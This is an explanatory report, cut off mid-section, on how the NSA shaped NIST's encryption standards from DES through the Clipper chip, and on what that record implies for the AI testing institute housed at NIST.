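# NSA influence on NIST's cryptographic standards and what it implies for an AI institute at NIST

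## NIST, the NSA and the AI institute housed at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards, including the encryption standards that US civilian agencies must follow. Banks, software companies and some foreign governments have also adopted these encryption standards. NIST has relied on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks the codes that protect them, for help with this work since the 1970s. In 2013, documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked to the press suggested that one of NIST's standards contained a back door, a hidden way past its protection. NIST now also houses an institute that tests AI models and works with defence and intelligence agencies. The history of the encryption standards therefore bears on how far a civilian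 testing body can depend on such agencies and still produce results that outsiders have reason to believe.

### A measurement agency that writes encryption standards

NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. It is a non-regulatory agency, so it does not license or fine companies. Its staff work out how to measure and test new technology and how to make products from different makers work together. Kostyuk and Landau explain in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022) that this work helps turn a promising prototype into a product that sells.

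The Brooks Act of 1965 gave the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, the job of advising the government on "automatic data processing". In the early 1970s officials realised that civilian agencies needed a standard way to encrypt their sensitive data. The NSA had the expertise and was the obvious choice to write the standard, but publishing it would have exposed design techniques the NSA wanted to keep secret, so the task went to the Bureau. The Bureau had no cryptographers on its staff when it asked for proposals in 1973. Congress later wrote this arrangement into law, making NIST responsible for the standards and requiring it to consult the NSA.

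### How a NIST standard travels

NIST publishes its cryptographic work in two main forms, the more formal of which is the Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS). NIST announces a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, takes public comments, and sends the final text to the Secretary of Commerce for approval. Civilian agencies must follow the standard where its applicability section makes it mandatory. According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, they can no longer waive it, because a 2002 law ended the waiver process. The requirement also applies to government contractors and to state agencies that run federal programmes such as Medicaid, but not to national security systems.

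A Special Publication is a guideline or recommendation, and needs no signature from the Secretary. It binds an agency only if a law or policy elsewhere requires compliance, and a company only if a contract does. NIST began its 800 series, on computer security, in 1990. According to NIST (2016), a FIPS usually specifies a basic building block such as a cipher, while Special Publications cover methods that build on those blocks, including ways of generating random numbers.

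Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator at the centre of the 2013 affair, appeared in a Special Publication, SP 800-90. Kostyuk and Landau mistakenly call it a FIPS, though the difference mattered less in practice than one might expect from the labels. Vendors must pass testing against FIPS 140 before they can sell cryptographic products to the federal government, as IEEE's *NIST Standards* notes, and the algorithms NIST accepts in that testing include many from Special Publications. Vendors can therefore have a commercial reason to build in an algorithm that NIST only recommends.

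Federal purchasing accounts for much of the spread of NIST's standards beyond the government. The US government is a very large customer, and a vendor that has built a cipher into equipment for it has little reason to design a second version for other buyers. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which NIST issued as a FIPS in 1977, spread in this way into equipment used by private industry and, at times, foreign governments. Other standards bodies also copy NIST's work. DES became an American National Standard in 1981, just as banks were moving to electronic transactions. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), became part of an international standard for ciphers and of the specifications for wireless networks. It is also compulsory in one version of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

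No US law obliges a bank in Frankfurt to use NIST's cryptographic standards. Outside the federal government, adoption rests on trust, and NIST has a reputation as an "honest broker" that favours neither a company nor a country. Kostyuk and Landau trace the phrase to a congressional hearing in 2000. Carl Cargill, who directed standards work at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, contrasted NIST with industry consortia, where people always wondered what each member stood to gain. Representative Constance Morella answered by calling NIST a "well-credentialed, honest broker". The hearing was friendly, so it is weak evidence that NIST was impartial, but it is better evidence that industry valued NIST for having nothing to sell. NIST's partnership with the NSA, which has a stake in how strong the world's encryption is, puts that neutrality at risk.

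### Ciphers, keys and curves

A cipher is a method for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits, can unscramble it. Cryptographers publish the method so that others can look for flaws, and keep only the key secret, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They consider a cipher strong if the only way to read the scrambled text without the key is to try every possible key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

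In the older kind of system, the sender and the recipient share one key. This is awkward for a shopper and an online shop that have never met and can only agree on a key over an open network. Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle solved the problem in 1976 with public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key that anybody may see and a private key that the user keeps secret. Only the private key can decrypt what the public key has encrypted. Public-key methods are slow, so software typically uses them to send a shared key and then encrypts the message with an ordinary cipher.

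A digital signature uses a similar pair of keys to prove where a message came from. The signer computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. In practice, the signer first runs the message through a hash function, which reduces an input of any length to a short output. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output.

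All of these tools need keys that nobody can guess. Physical noise supplies truly random bits, but too slowly for the number of keys that modern traffic requires. A random-number generator (strictly, a pseudo-random one) stretches a short random seed into a long stream of bits that no feasible computation can distinguish from truly random ones. An eavesdropper who can predict that stream can compute the same keys as the user's device and read the traffic, however strong the cipher is.

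A back door is a hidden property of a system that lets anyone who knows a secret get past its protection. Kostyuk and Landau liken it to a key under a doormat, though a well-made cryptographic back door is harder to exploit than that, because an outsider may see exactly where it is and still be unable to use it.

Elliptic curves, which Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed for cryptography in the 1980s, make that sort of design possible. Their ordinary attraction is economy: they give the same protection as older public-key methods with much shorter keys, which suits phones and other small devices. In the form that matters here, an elliptic curve is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as

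y² = x³ + ax + b,

where x and y are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by p. One additional point plays the part of zero. A fixed rule adds any two points and gives another point of the set, so that 3P, for example, means P + P + P.

Multiplying a point by a number is easy even when the number is enormous, because it can be done by repeated doubling and adding. For example, three doublings of P give 2P, 4P and 8P, and adding 8P + 4P + P gives 13P. A 256-bit multiplier takes at most 255 doublings and 255 additions, which a phone does in an instant.

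Reversing this is another matter. Suppose an attacker sees P and Q, knows that Q = dP, and wants the number d. On the toy curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with p = 17, which has only 19 points, she can list all the multiples of P until Q turns up. On a well-chosen curve with about 2²⁵⁶ points, the best published methods for ordinary computers need something like 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than anyone can carry out. (A large quantum computer could do it, which is why NIST has been replacing these methods.)

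But a person who picks d first and then publishes P and Q knows d without solving anything. If a standard's designer publishes two such points without explaining their origin, users cannot tell whether the designer kept d. Risks like this make cryptographers wary of any constant (a fixed number in a standard) whose origin the designer does not disclose.

### One agency with two missions

The NSA is part of the Defense Department. In a flyer for the public, it described its staff as "codemakers and codebreakers" (NSA 2019). The codebreakers do signals intelligence, which means gathering information that foreign adversaries want to keep secret. The codemakers protect US national security systems from theft and damage, a mission the agency used to call information assurance and now calls cybersecurity.

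For most of the NSA's history, its two missions could coexist without much friction. Greer (2010) describes foreign collection and the protection of sensitive American systems as running in separate arenas. An agency can attack foreign systems and strengthen its own country's as long as the two sides use different machines and ciphers. A public standard that spreads around the world removes that separation, because the cipher that protects a hospital in Ohio may also protect the phone of a foreign minister the NSA wants to monitor. Any weakness in that cipher then helps foreign collection but makes American systems less secure.

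The NSA also has reasons to want strong standards. It has approved some of NIST's algorithms for protecting classified information up to the Top Secret level, so a flaw that a foreign service could find would expose American secrets along with everyone else's. This is partly why a back door is more tempting than an ordinary weakness. If only the NSA holds the secret, it can read other people's traffic while rivals cannot, and its spying and defensive missions no longer seem to conflict. They conflict again if the secret leaks, or if outsiders discover the back door and stop trusting the standards that the agency's defensive side needs people to use.

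Even if the NSA's advice were always sound, secrecy would make it hard to check. NSA staff may know of attacks that they cannot describe, and US law forbids naming some of these staff in public, as NIST notes in explaining how it credits outside contributors. When the NSA recommends a change without giving reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it repairs a hidden flaw or plants one. A standards agency with few cryptographers of its own may be no better able to tell.

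In December 2013, after the Snowden leaks, a panel advising President Obama proposed splitting the NSA. The panel's report, the President's Review Group's *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), recommended moving the agency's defensive arm, then the Information Assurance Directorate, out of the NSA. The national security blog emptywheel gave the panel's reasons in *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016): to end the conflict of interest, to stop the offensive side from overshadowing the defensive one, and to win back the trust of security experts outside government. Obama did not accept the proposal. In its 2016 account of its procedures, NIST acknowledged a "possibility for tension" between its commitment to strong cryptography and the missions of law enforcement and national security agencies. It added that it makes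 its decisions independently, but only the individual cases can show whether it does.

### The AI institute

The AI institute at NIST began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By late October the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

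The institute's position resembles that of NIST's cryptographers. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of whether their models could, for example, help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon. Its charter, on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also commits it to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and on the evaluations themselves. An executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA a leading part in testing AI models. As in cryptography, a civilian body now shares technical work with the NSA, which has expertise the institute needs but also has secrets it cannot publish and its own interest in what the technology can do.

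NIST's record in cryptography offers mixed evidence of what can happen when an AI testing body at NIST depends on intelligence agencies. NSA advice made one standard stronger, though outsiders could confirm this only many years later, but another, Dual_EC_DRBG, had a back door. The comparison is also limited because the cryptographic record concerns published algorithms, which any mathematician with enough patience can analyze, while a tester can keep an AI test's questions and scoring secret indefinitely.

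## The Data Encryption Standard, 1973 to 1999

The National Bureau of Standards started a computer security project in 1972 and soon wanted a cipher it could publish. Ruth Davis, who ran the Bureau's computing institute, asked the NSA to help judge the candidates. She had few other experts to ask. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) gives the Bureau's estimate that fewer than 50 people outside the NSA researched cryptography, all of them in universities or industrial laboratories.

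The Bureau's first public request for ciphers, in May 1973, drew no submission that met its criteria. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective on the project, the Bureau hired Dennis Branstad from the NSA that year to run the work and issued a second request in August 1974. IBM submitted a descendant of Lucifer, a cipher that IBM researcher Horst Feistel had designed and that Lloyds Bank in London had wanted for its cash dispensers.

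The NSA judged IBM's entry and, according to its historian Thomas Johnson, also worked on the design. Johnson described this in a top-secret study, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, and the NSA approved the relevant volume for release, with deletions, in 2007. He wrote that the agency had begun designing its own cipher when one of its deputy directors learned that Walter Tuchman of IBM was adapting Lucifer for general use. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work on the design jointly.

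Some NSA officials opposed helping because a good public cipher could spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of US officials and defence contractors on a large scale, and those who favoured protecting American communications prevailed. To limit the damage, officials then asked whether a cipher could be weak enough for someone with very expensive equipment to break by brute force, which means trying every key, but resist all other attacks. The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the design against those other attacks and pressed IBM for a shorter key.

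The Bureau published the design for comment in March 1975, held two workshops on it in 1976 and issued it as DES in 1977.

### How DES scrambles a block

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and runs sixteen rounds of the same procedure. In each round it expands one half from 32 bits to 48 by repeating some of them, then combines the result with 48 bits from the key using exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The combined 48 bits go through eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. DES shuffles the 32 bits that come out, XORs them into the other half, and swaps the halves for the next round.

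The S-boxes are the only part of DES that is not linear. Without them, an attacker could write each output bit as a simple sum of message bits and key bits, and solve for the key with ordinary algebra. The cipher's security therefore depends heavily on the numbers in the S-boxes, and a weak choice of numbers may not be obvious.

### From 64 bits to 56

A DES key is nominally 64 bits long, but eight of those bits are used only to catch errors in entering the key, which leaves 56 that an attacker has to guess. Johnson writes that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to go from 64 bits to 48, and that the two sides compromised on 56, half the reduction the NSA had asked for. Kostyuk and Landau write, more strongly, that NSA pressure forced the shorter key on IBM. In both accounts, the NSA wanted a weaker key than IBM had started with.

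The key size was public, so outsiders could argue about it. In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), Diffie and Hellman, known for their work on public-key cryptography, estimated that a special-purpose machine to search all the keys would cost $20 million, and that the price would fall to $200,000 within ten years. The Bureau's first workshop had reached a more reassuring conclusion. According to Meissner's summary in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976), a machine that could search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars, and none would be in operation before 1990. Tuchman thought the machine would cost ten times Diffie and Hellman's figure and that nobody would build it.

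Bureau officials also calculated that one unit of their own DES equipment would need about 17,000 years to try every key. But as Branstad explained at the same workshop, the search can be divided among machines, and a million such units would have finished in about six days.

At the second workshop, in September 1976, the mathematicians' working group agreed that a 56-bit key was acceptable, 64 bits would have been better and 48 would have been unacceptable. The group did not know that the NSA had asked for 48. By then there was also commercial pressure to leave the key length unchanged. Motorola had told the Bureau that making its chip 10 per cent more complex would probably delay production by about two years. Robert Morris of Bell Labs thought DES was secure enough against people with purely economic motives, but not against those with political or military aims, which now looks like the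 most accurate judgement made at the meeting.

By June 1997, DES could be broken by brute force, but the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, and the director of the FBI told a House committee that the government could not break into encrypted messages this way. A network of volunteers' computers had just taken five months to find one DES key, and the two officials cited this as proof that such searches were impractical. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that opposed US controls on encryption, decided to respond by building a machine to search for DES keys.

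According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions* (1998), fewer than ten people, none of them full time, built the machine for less than $250,000. It used about 1,500 custom chips controlled by an ordinary personal computer. On 13 July 1998 the team started it on a contest message from RSA Laboratories, and it found the key 56 hours later. EFF had a political point to make, but readers don't have to trust EFF to accept the result, because the team had to produce the contest's correct answer.

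The machine tested an average of 88.8 billion keys a second. There are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, so a full search at that rate takes

7.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (8.88 × 10¹⁰ per second) ≈ 811,000 seconds,

or 9.4 days. The right key turns up on average halfway through, after 4.7 days. EFF had some luck and found it after a quarter of the search. Eight more bits would multiply the work by 2⁸ = 256:

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at EFF's 1998 rate |
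|---|---|---|
| 48 bits (the NSA's request) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.4 days |
| 64 bits (IBM's starting point) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 years |

The eight lost bits would have made the cipher 256 times harder to break. Hellman told the 1976 workshop that the computer time needed for a calculation had been falling tenfold every five years. On that trend, the extra bits would have extended the cipher's useful life against an attacker with a fixed budget by about twelve years.

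Diffie and Hellman had been right that a search machine was feasible, but too optimistic about its price. They had expected that by the late 1980s a $200,000 machine would find a key in a day or less. EFF's machine cost about that much a decade later and was slower. Governments have more to spend than EFF did, and in 1998 an intelligence agency could have bought at least 80 copies of the machine for $20 million and tried every key in under three hours.

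In January 1999 a worldwide team that included EFF found another key in less than 23 hours, reaching a speed of 240 billion keys a second (EFF 1999). That year NIST revised the standard to recommend Triple DES, which runs the cipher three times with two or three different keys, while it was choosing a replacement for DES.

### Suspicion of the S-boxes

Outsiders found the tables harder to assess than the key. The tables' 512 numbers were public, but IBM would not explain how it had chosen the numbers.

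Neil Sloane of Bell Labs remarked at the September 1976 workshop that the tables looked constructed, not random. Tuchman agreed and said that IBM had chosen them to make the cipher stronger. He explained that IBM had discovered, when applying for permission to export the design, that it had unintentionally used classified principles, and that the NSA had asked the company not to reveal them. The NSA had also asked IBM to keep secret the attacks IBM had tried on its own cipher.

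Branstad and colleagues record that this convinced most of the participants, but not all. Hellman said that the NSA plainly had an interest in imposing a weak cipher. John Scantlin, whose company Lexar was considering DES to protect large transfers of money, feared that the tables could hide a trap door (now called a back door). Lexar had worked out how the cipher operated but not why it was designed that way, and its analysis had made him more uneasy. Diffie asked how the government could base a public standard on classified design principles.

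The Bureau replied that a standard could be issued without its design criteria if manufacturers could build it from the published text and competitors had an equal chance to do so. That was true, but it addressed compatibility, and Diffie had asked whether users could trust the design. A bank could build DES correctly and still have no way of judging whether the tables contained a trap.

The NSA responded to Lexar's analysis in June 1977, at the Bureau's request. It went through the paper almost page by page and repeatedly answered that a structure was interesting but that no security weakness had been discovered. It also confirmed that some of the patterns Lexar had noticed were deliberate, including that changing a single bit going into an S-box always changes at least two of the bits coming out. The agency did not explain the purpose of this property, and Lexar had no means of recognising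 that it was one of the cipher's main defences.

### The Senate's inquiry

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence took up the accusations in late 1977. Its staff interviewed people at the NSA, the Bureau and IBM, as well as scientists outside government, and wrote a classified study. The committee released only a short version to the public, the *Unclassified Summary* (1978).

The committee found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly helped with the structure of the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design in any way. It said that IBM had invented the algorithm, made all the relevant decisions, and agreed that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. The committee noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which is some evidence that the agency did not think an ordinary criminal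 or a rival intelligence service would find a quick way to break it.

So from 1978 the public knew that the NSA had influenced the key length. Nothing in the summary indicated that the agency had asked for 48 bits, or that some of its officials had wanted a cipher they might be able to break. "Convinced" is a generous word for the bargaining in Johnson's account, and IBM could have agreed that 56 bits was enough even if the NSA had wanted a shorter key for its own reasons.

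The committee wrote that it was in no position to settle scientific arguments about how long a search would take, but reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years. That estimate held up well against publicly known attackers, who needed almost twenty years to break DES. The committee's finding on the S-boxes was firmer and, as later work showed, correct. But it rested on interviews and documents that readers could not see, and the design criteria stayed secret, so a sceptic in 1978 had no way to check it.

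### Differential cryptanalysis

The evidence came from outside the government. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened, eight-round version of DES at a 1989 conference, without explaining how it worked. He and Eli Biham had been developing the method, differential cryptanalysis, since 1988 and published it in a series of papers soon afterwards.

The attacker in this method gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen, and studies the differences between the results. This helps because XOR cancels the key. If a and b are the corresponding bits of the two messages on their way into an S-box, and k is the secret key material, then

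(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The attacker does not know the two inputs to the S-box, but he does know the difference between them. Any given difference has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and in a badly designed S-box most of those pairs might produce the same output difference. He could then predict how a difference would change from round to round, and use the pairs that followed the prediction to work out bits of the key.

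Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's original team, published its design criteria in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis, which it called the "T attack", by 1974 and had built the S-boxes to resist it. One rule allowed no more than eight of the 32 input pairs with a given difference to produce the same output difference, so an attacker's guess at any one S-box would be right at most a quarter of the time. The property that Lexar had noticed made a small difference spread to several S-boxes in neighbouring rounds, so the attacker had to guess correctly many times.

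The team also singled out the most dangerous pattern it could find, one that disturbs three adjacent S-boxes in every second round, and arranged the tables to make it unlikely. The best version of that pattern still succeeds with probability 35/8192, or about 1 in 234, every two rounds. Biham and Shamir's best attack needs it to hold for twelve rounds, which means six successes in a row:

234⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

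An attacker would therefore have to persuade the key's owner to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, more than a thousand terabytes of data. It was far more practical for attackers to try all the keys on their own equipment.

Coppersmith was defending his own work and admitted to strong opinions about it. His technical claims are still easy to trust because anyone can test the published tables against the criteria. He wrote that, after discussions with the NSA, the team kept the criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. This explanation is harder to verify, though it fits Tuchman's remarks in 1976.

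The accounts disagree about how much of the strengthening was the NSA's work. Coppersmith credits IBM and mentions only technical advice from the agency. Johnson describes the NSA working closely with IBM to strengthen the tables, and NIST says the agency recommended changes to them. In 1976 Tuchman had told the workshop that IBM alone was responsible. The safest conclusion is that the NSA supported the strengthening and probably contributed to it. The designers also had not foreseen every attack. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui introduced linear cryptanalysis, which needed less text than Biham and Shamir's attack. Coppersmith did not recall the team using the rule that would have best protected DES against it, but he still judged the new attack much harder to carry out than trying every key.

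Both of the NSA's interventions fit the aim that Johnson describes. The strong tables blocked clever attacks that a small group of mathematicians might find, while the short key allowed an expensive attack that a rich agency could afford. The critics of 1976 could work out for themselves that the short key was dangerous, and they were right, but the NSA's request for 48 bits stayed secret for decades. Their suspicions about the tables were wrong, but they could not evaluate the tables for more than a decade because IBM and the NSA were hiding the attack that the tables were designed to resist.

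## The 1987 law, the 1989 agreement and the Clipper chip

The Bureau had turned to the NSA for help with DES. In September 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA authority over the Bureau's computer security standards. Foreign intelligence services could intercept unclassified government traffic and piece secrets together from it, and the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), usually known as NSDD-145, was meant to address this. The directive made the NSA's director responsible for protecting this "sensitive, but unclassified" information as well as classified material, with authority to "review and approve all standards" for the security of government computers and telecommunications. The Bureau could still issue a FIPS on computer security, but only with the approval of a steering group that included the Secretary of Defense,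 the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence, but not the Secretary of Commerce, who oversaw the Bureau.

An official in the NSA director's office later wrote in a memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and quotes it in its short history, *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

Banks had reason to worry about an NSA with this much authority. In 1985 the agency announced that after 1987 it would stop endorsing new products that used DES. It wanted industry to move to a secret cipher under its control. A representative of the American Bankers Association told a House subcommittee in 1987 that the NSA might control the keys, that switching would be expensive, and that banks could not use a classified cipher abroad. According to *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors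 at the General Accounting Office (GAO), the NSA also recommended restricting DES to electronic financial transactions. The Bureau declined and renewed DES in 1988 without the restriction.

Congress had by then responded to NSDD-145 with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The Act made the Bureau, soon to become NIST, responsible for writing security standards for federal systems that held sensitive but unclassified information. The Bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate". The President could reject or change a standard, but could not delegate that power, and had to notify two congressional committees of any such decision and publish a notice in the Federal Register. Anyone who wanted to overrule NIST on national security grounds therefore had to persuade the President to do so publicly.

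### The 1989 memorandum

The Act left open how often NIST had to ask the NSA for advice and what would happen if NIST disliked the advice. The two agencies settled this in a memorandum of understanding in March 1989. Raymond Kammer, NIST's acting director, signed it with Vice Admiral William Studeman, the NSA's director. Kammer was the son of two NSA employees and, as Kostyuk and Landau recount, was deeply concerned about protecting national security and law enforcement interests in cryptography.

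*Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) reprints the text of the 1989 memorandum. In it, NIST agreed to request the NSA's help on "all matters related to cryptographic algorithms and cryptographic techniques", whereas the 1987 Act had let NIST judge when advice was appropriate. The memorandum also set up a Technical Working Group of six federal employees, three chosen by each agency, to review security techniques for sensitive federal systems before NIST made them public, "to ensure they are consistent with the national security of the United States".

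If the agencies could not resolve an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and from there it could go to the President through the National Security Council. No action could be taken on the issue "until it is resolved."

The two sides were formally equal, with three members each, so neither could outvote the other and a deadlock stopped the work. This favoured whichever agency preferred to have no standard, which in cryptography was usually the NSA. An appeal was also unattractive to NIST, because the Secretary of Defense, not the Secretary of Commerce, would speak for national security.

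GAO objected within six weeks. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told a House subcommittee that NIST seemed to have granted the NSA "more than the consultative role envisioned in the act". He pointed out that the memorandum allowed matters to go to the President before a standard existed, so the President could stop a standard without notifying Congress. NIST replied that the clause covered only proposals for new research and gave the working group no power to approve standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay a project NIST thought worthwhile. He also acknowledged that a determined Secretary of Commerce might keep control, since the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary.

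The agencies sent Congress a letter of clarification that December but did not change the memorandum. In 1993 GAO reported that NIST "follows NSA's lead in developing certain cryptographic standards". In 1994 *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA "much more authority than the act itself had granted or envisioned".

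Officials at both agencies told the Office of Technology Assessment that the NSA's role was only advisory and that critics had misunderstood it. They noted that nobody had ever used the Act's procedure for presidential disapproval, and took this as a sign that the relationship worked well. GAO had likewise found that neither agency had ever taken a dispute to the two Secretaries. But the lack of appeals could also mean that NIST gave way early, and GAO's examples suggest that it often did.

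In 1989 NIST wanted to write a standard for generating DES keys at random, so that nobody could predict them, and asked the NSA to help. NIST said it wanted each agency to be able to make its own keys. The NSA disapproved, offered to generate keys for federal agencies itself, and gave no help with the standard. NIST then dropped it. According to a NIST memorandum that GAO examined, the NSA's chief concern was that the standard would help the private sector develop stronger key management, and so better security.

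The NSA had a serious argument for early consultation. Clinton Brooks, special assistant to its director, told the Office of Technology Assessment that if the agency waited to object until NIST announced a proposed standard, the technology would already be public. Foreign intelligence targets could then use the cipher even if the government withdrew it. This explains why the NSA wanted to see proposals in advance, but not why an unresolved objection had to stop all work. GAO reported which agency prevailed but did not assess whether the NSA's concerns were justified.

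### The digital signature dispute

NIST first invited proposals for a public-key standard in 1982 and abandoned the project at the NSA's request. It tried again in 1989, through the new working group. According to GAO, NIST wanted an unclassified, published algorithm that would run in both hardware and software and, preferably, could both sign messages and send secret keys securely. NIST's members of the group favoured RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented in the 1970s.

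RSA can do both jobs because its two operations undo each other. The owner publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, and keeping only the remainder after division by n (written "mod n"), gives back the original number. The order of the two powers does not matter. Suppose that n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and that the message is the number 4. The owner signs it with the secret d, and anyone can check the signature with the public e:

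4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and 16³ mod 33 = 4.

A stranger who wants to send the owner the same message in secret uses the public e first, and only the owner can reverse it:

4³ mod 33 = 31, and 31⁷ mod 33 = 4.

In real keys, n is hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out d from the public numbers. If NIST had made RSA the federal signature standard, every product that met the standard would also have contained a good way to exchange encryption keys.

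Seven months after NIST's request, the NSA excluded RSA and proposed its own algorithm, which could produce signatures but not exchange keys. NIST's staff objected, but Kostyuk and Landau write that Kammer overruled them and deferred to the NSA's members. The NSA later told the Office of Technology Assessment that the documents released about the dispute were misleading, because NIST's management and the NSA had agreed on the signature standard. The two accounts are compatible, because NIST's technical staff had been overruled within their own agency.

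RSA was also patented, and NIST wanted a standard that anyone could use without paying royalties. The patent could explain why NIST chose a different signature algorithm, but not why it proposed no public-key method for exchanging keys. GAO attributed that omission to NSA and FBI concerns.

When NIST published the proposed Digital Signature Standard in August 1991, it did not at first mention that the NSA had designed the algorithm. Most private comments were negative. IBM, Apple, Lotus and Microsoft had already licensed RSA, and companies expected to need one signature method for the government and another for everyone else. RSA was also faster at checking signatures, which matters because a customer signs a cheque once but a bank may check the signature many times. In December 1991, the advisory board that Congress had created in 1987, which had to include an NSA member, voted to tell NIST's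 director that the standard had grave problems.

NIST did respond to one security objection by raising the maximum size of the main number in the algorithm from 512 bits to 1,024. It issued the standard in May 1994 and added RSA in a 1998 revision.

As with the DES key, the NSA got a standard that did less than NIST's side had wanted. But no one has shown that the signature standard had a hidden weakness. Its limitation was public, and users who needed to exchange keys could license RSA instead.

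### The Clipper chip

In 1990 the NSA proposed to NIST an encryption system called key escrow, in which outside custodians hold copies of users' keys so that the government can decrypt intercepted messages. According to GAO, NIST rejected it because the cipher would be secret and would not work in software. But in April 1993 President Clinton directed NIST to start writing a standard for it. Kostyuk and Landau count this among the disputes in which the NSA's members of the working group overrode NIST's, but in GAO's account the White House made the decisive move.

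The resulting Escrowed Encryption Standard, better known as Clipper after its microchip, covered telephone calls, faxes and data sent over telephone lines. The chip encrypted with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key, and two government custodians each kept one component of that key, so neither could reconstruct it alone.

For every conversation the users' chips agreed on a fresh session key. The sending chip also transmitted a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which it encrypted with a "family key" common to many chips:

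| Part of the access field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's identification number | 32 bits | Shows which chip's key to request |
| Session key, encrypted with the chip's own key | 80 bits | Allows decryption of the conversation |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Allows the receiving chip to detect a false field |

Police with legal authority to tap the line would use the family key to decrypt the field and read the identification number. They would then ask both custodians for their components, combine them to form the chip's key, and use it to recover the session key and decrypt the call.

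NIST published the proposal in July 1993 and received 320 comments. F. Lynn McNulty, its associate director for computer security, said that only two were supportive. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) lists 22 comments from government organisations, 22 from industry organisations and 276 from individuals, 225 of which EFF had collected and forwarded as e-mails. Many of these repeated EFF's arguments and so were not independent assessments, which makes the ratio a little less striking.

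Opposition also came from beyond EFF's supporters. Fifteen of the 22 industry organisations objected to the secret cipher. Nineteen of them, along with seven federal organisations, complained that the government had not announced important details of the escrow system. A member of NIST's own advisory board called the proposal "content-free".

NIST answered that the standard was voluntary, that independent experts had examined Skipjack, and that the cipher contained no trap doors. It said the cipher had to stay secret because manufacturers could otherwise build devices that used it without the escrow feature, and the government would have given its targets strong encryption it could not read. This argument is coherent, but it meant the public had to trust the cipher on the government's word. NIST made some technical changes in response to the comments and kept the classified cipher. The Secretary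 of Commerce approved the standard on NIST's recommendation in February 1994. The published text referred to Skipjack without specifying how it worked.

NIST also became one of the two custodians of the keys, and by late May 1994 it held them for 17,000 chips. This gave NIST, which industry valued for its neutrality, a role in wiretapping.

### Blaze's attack

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the system's strong encryption without giving the government access. The receiving chip would not decrypt a message that lacked the access field, and a user could not calculate a convincing false field without the family key. But the user could guess false fields and test them on his own equipment until it accepted one.

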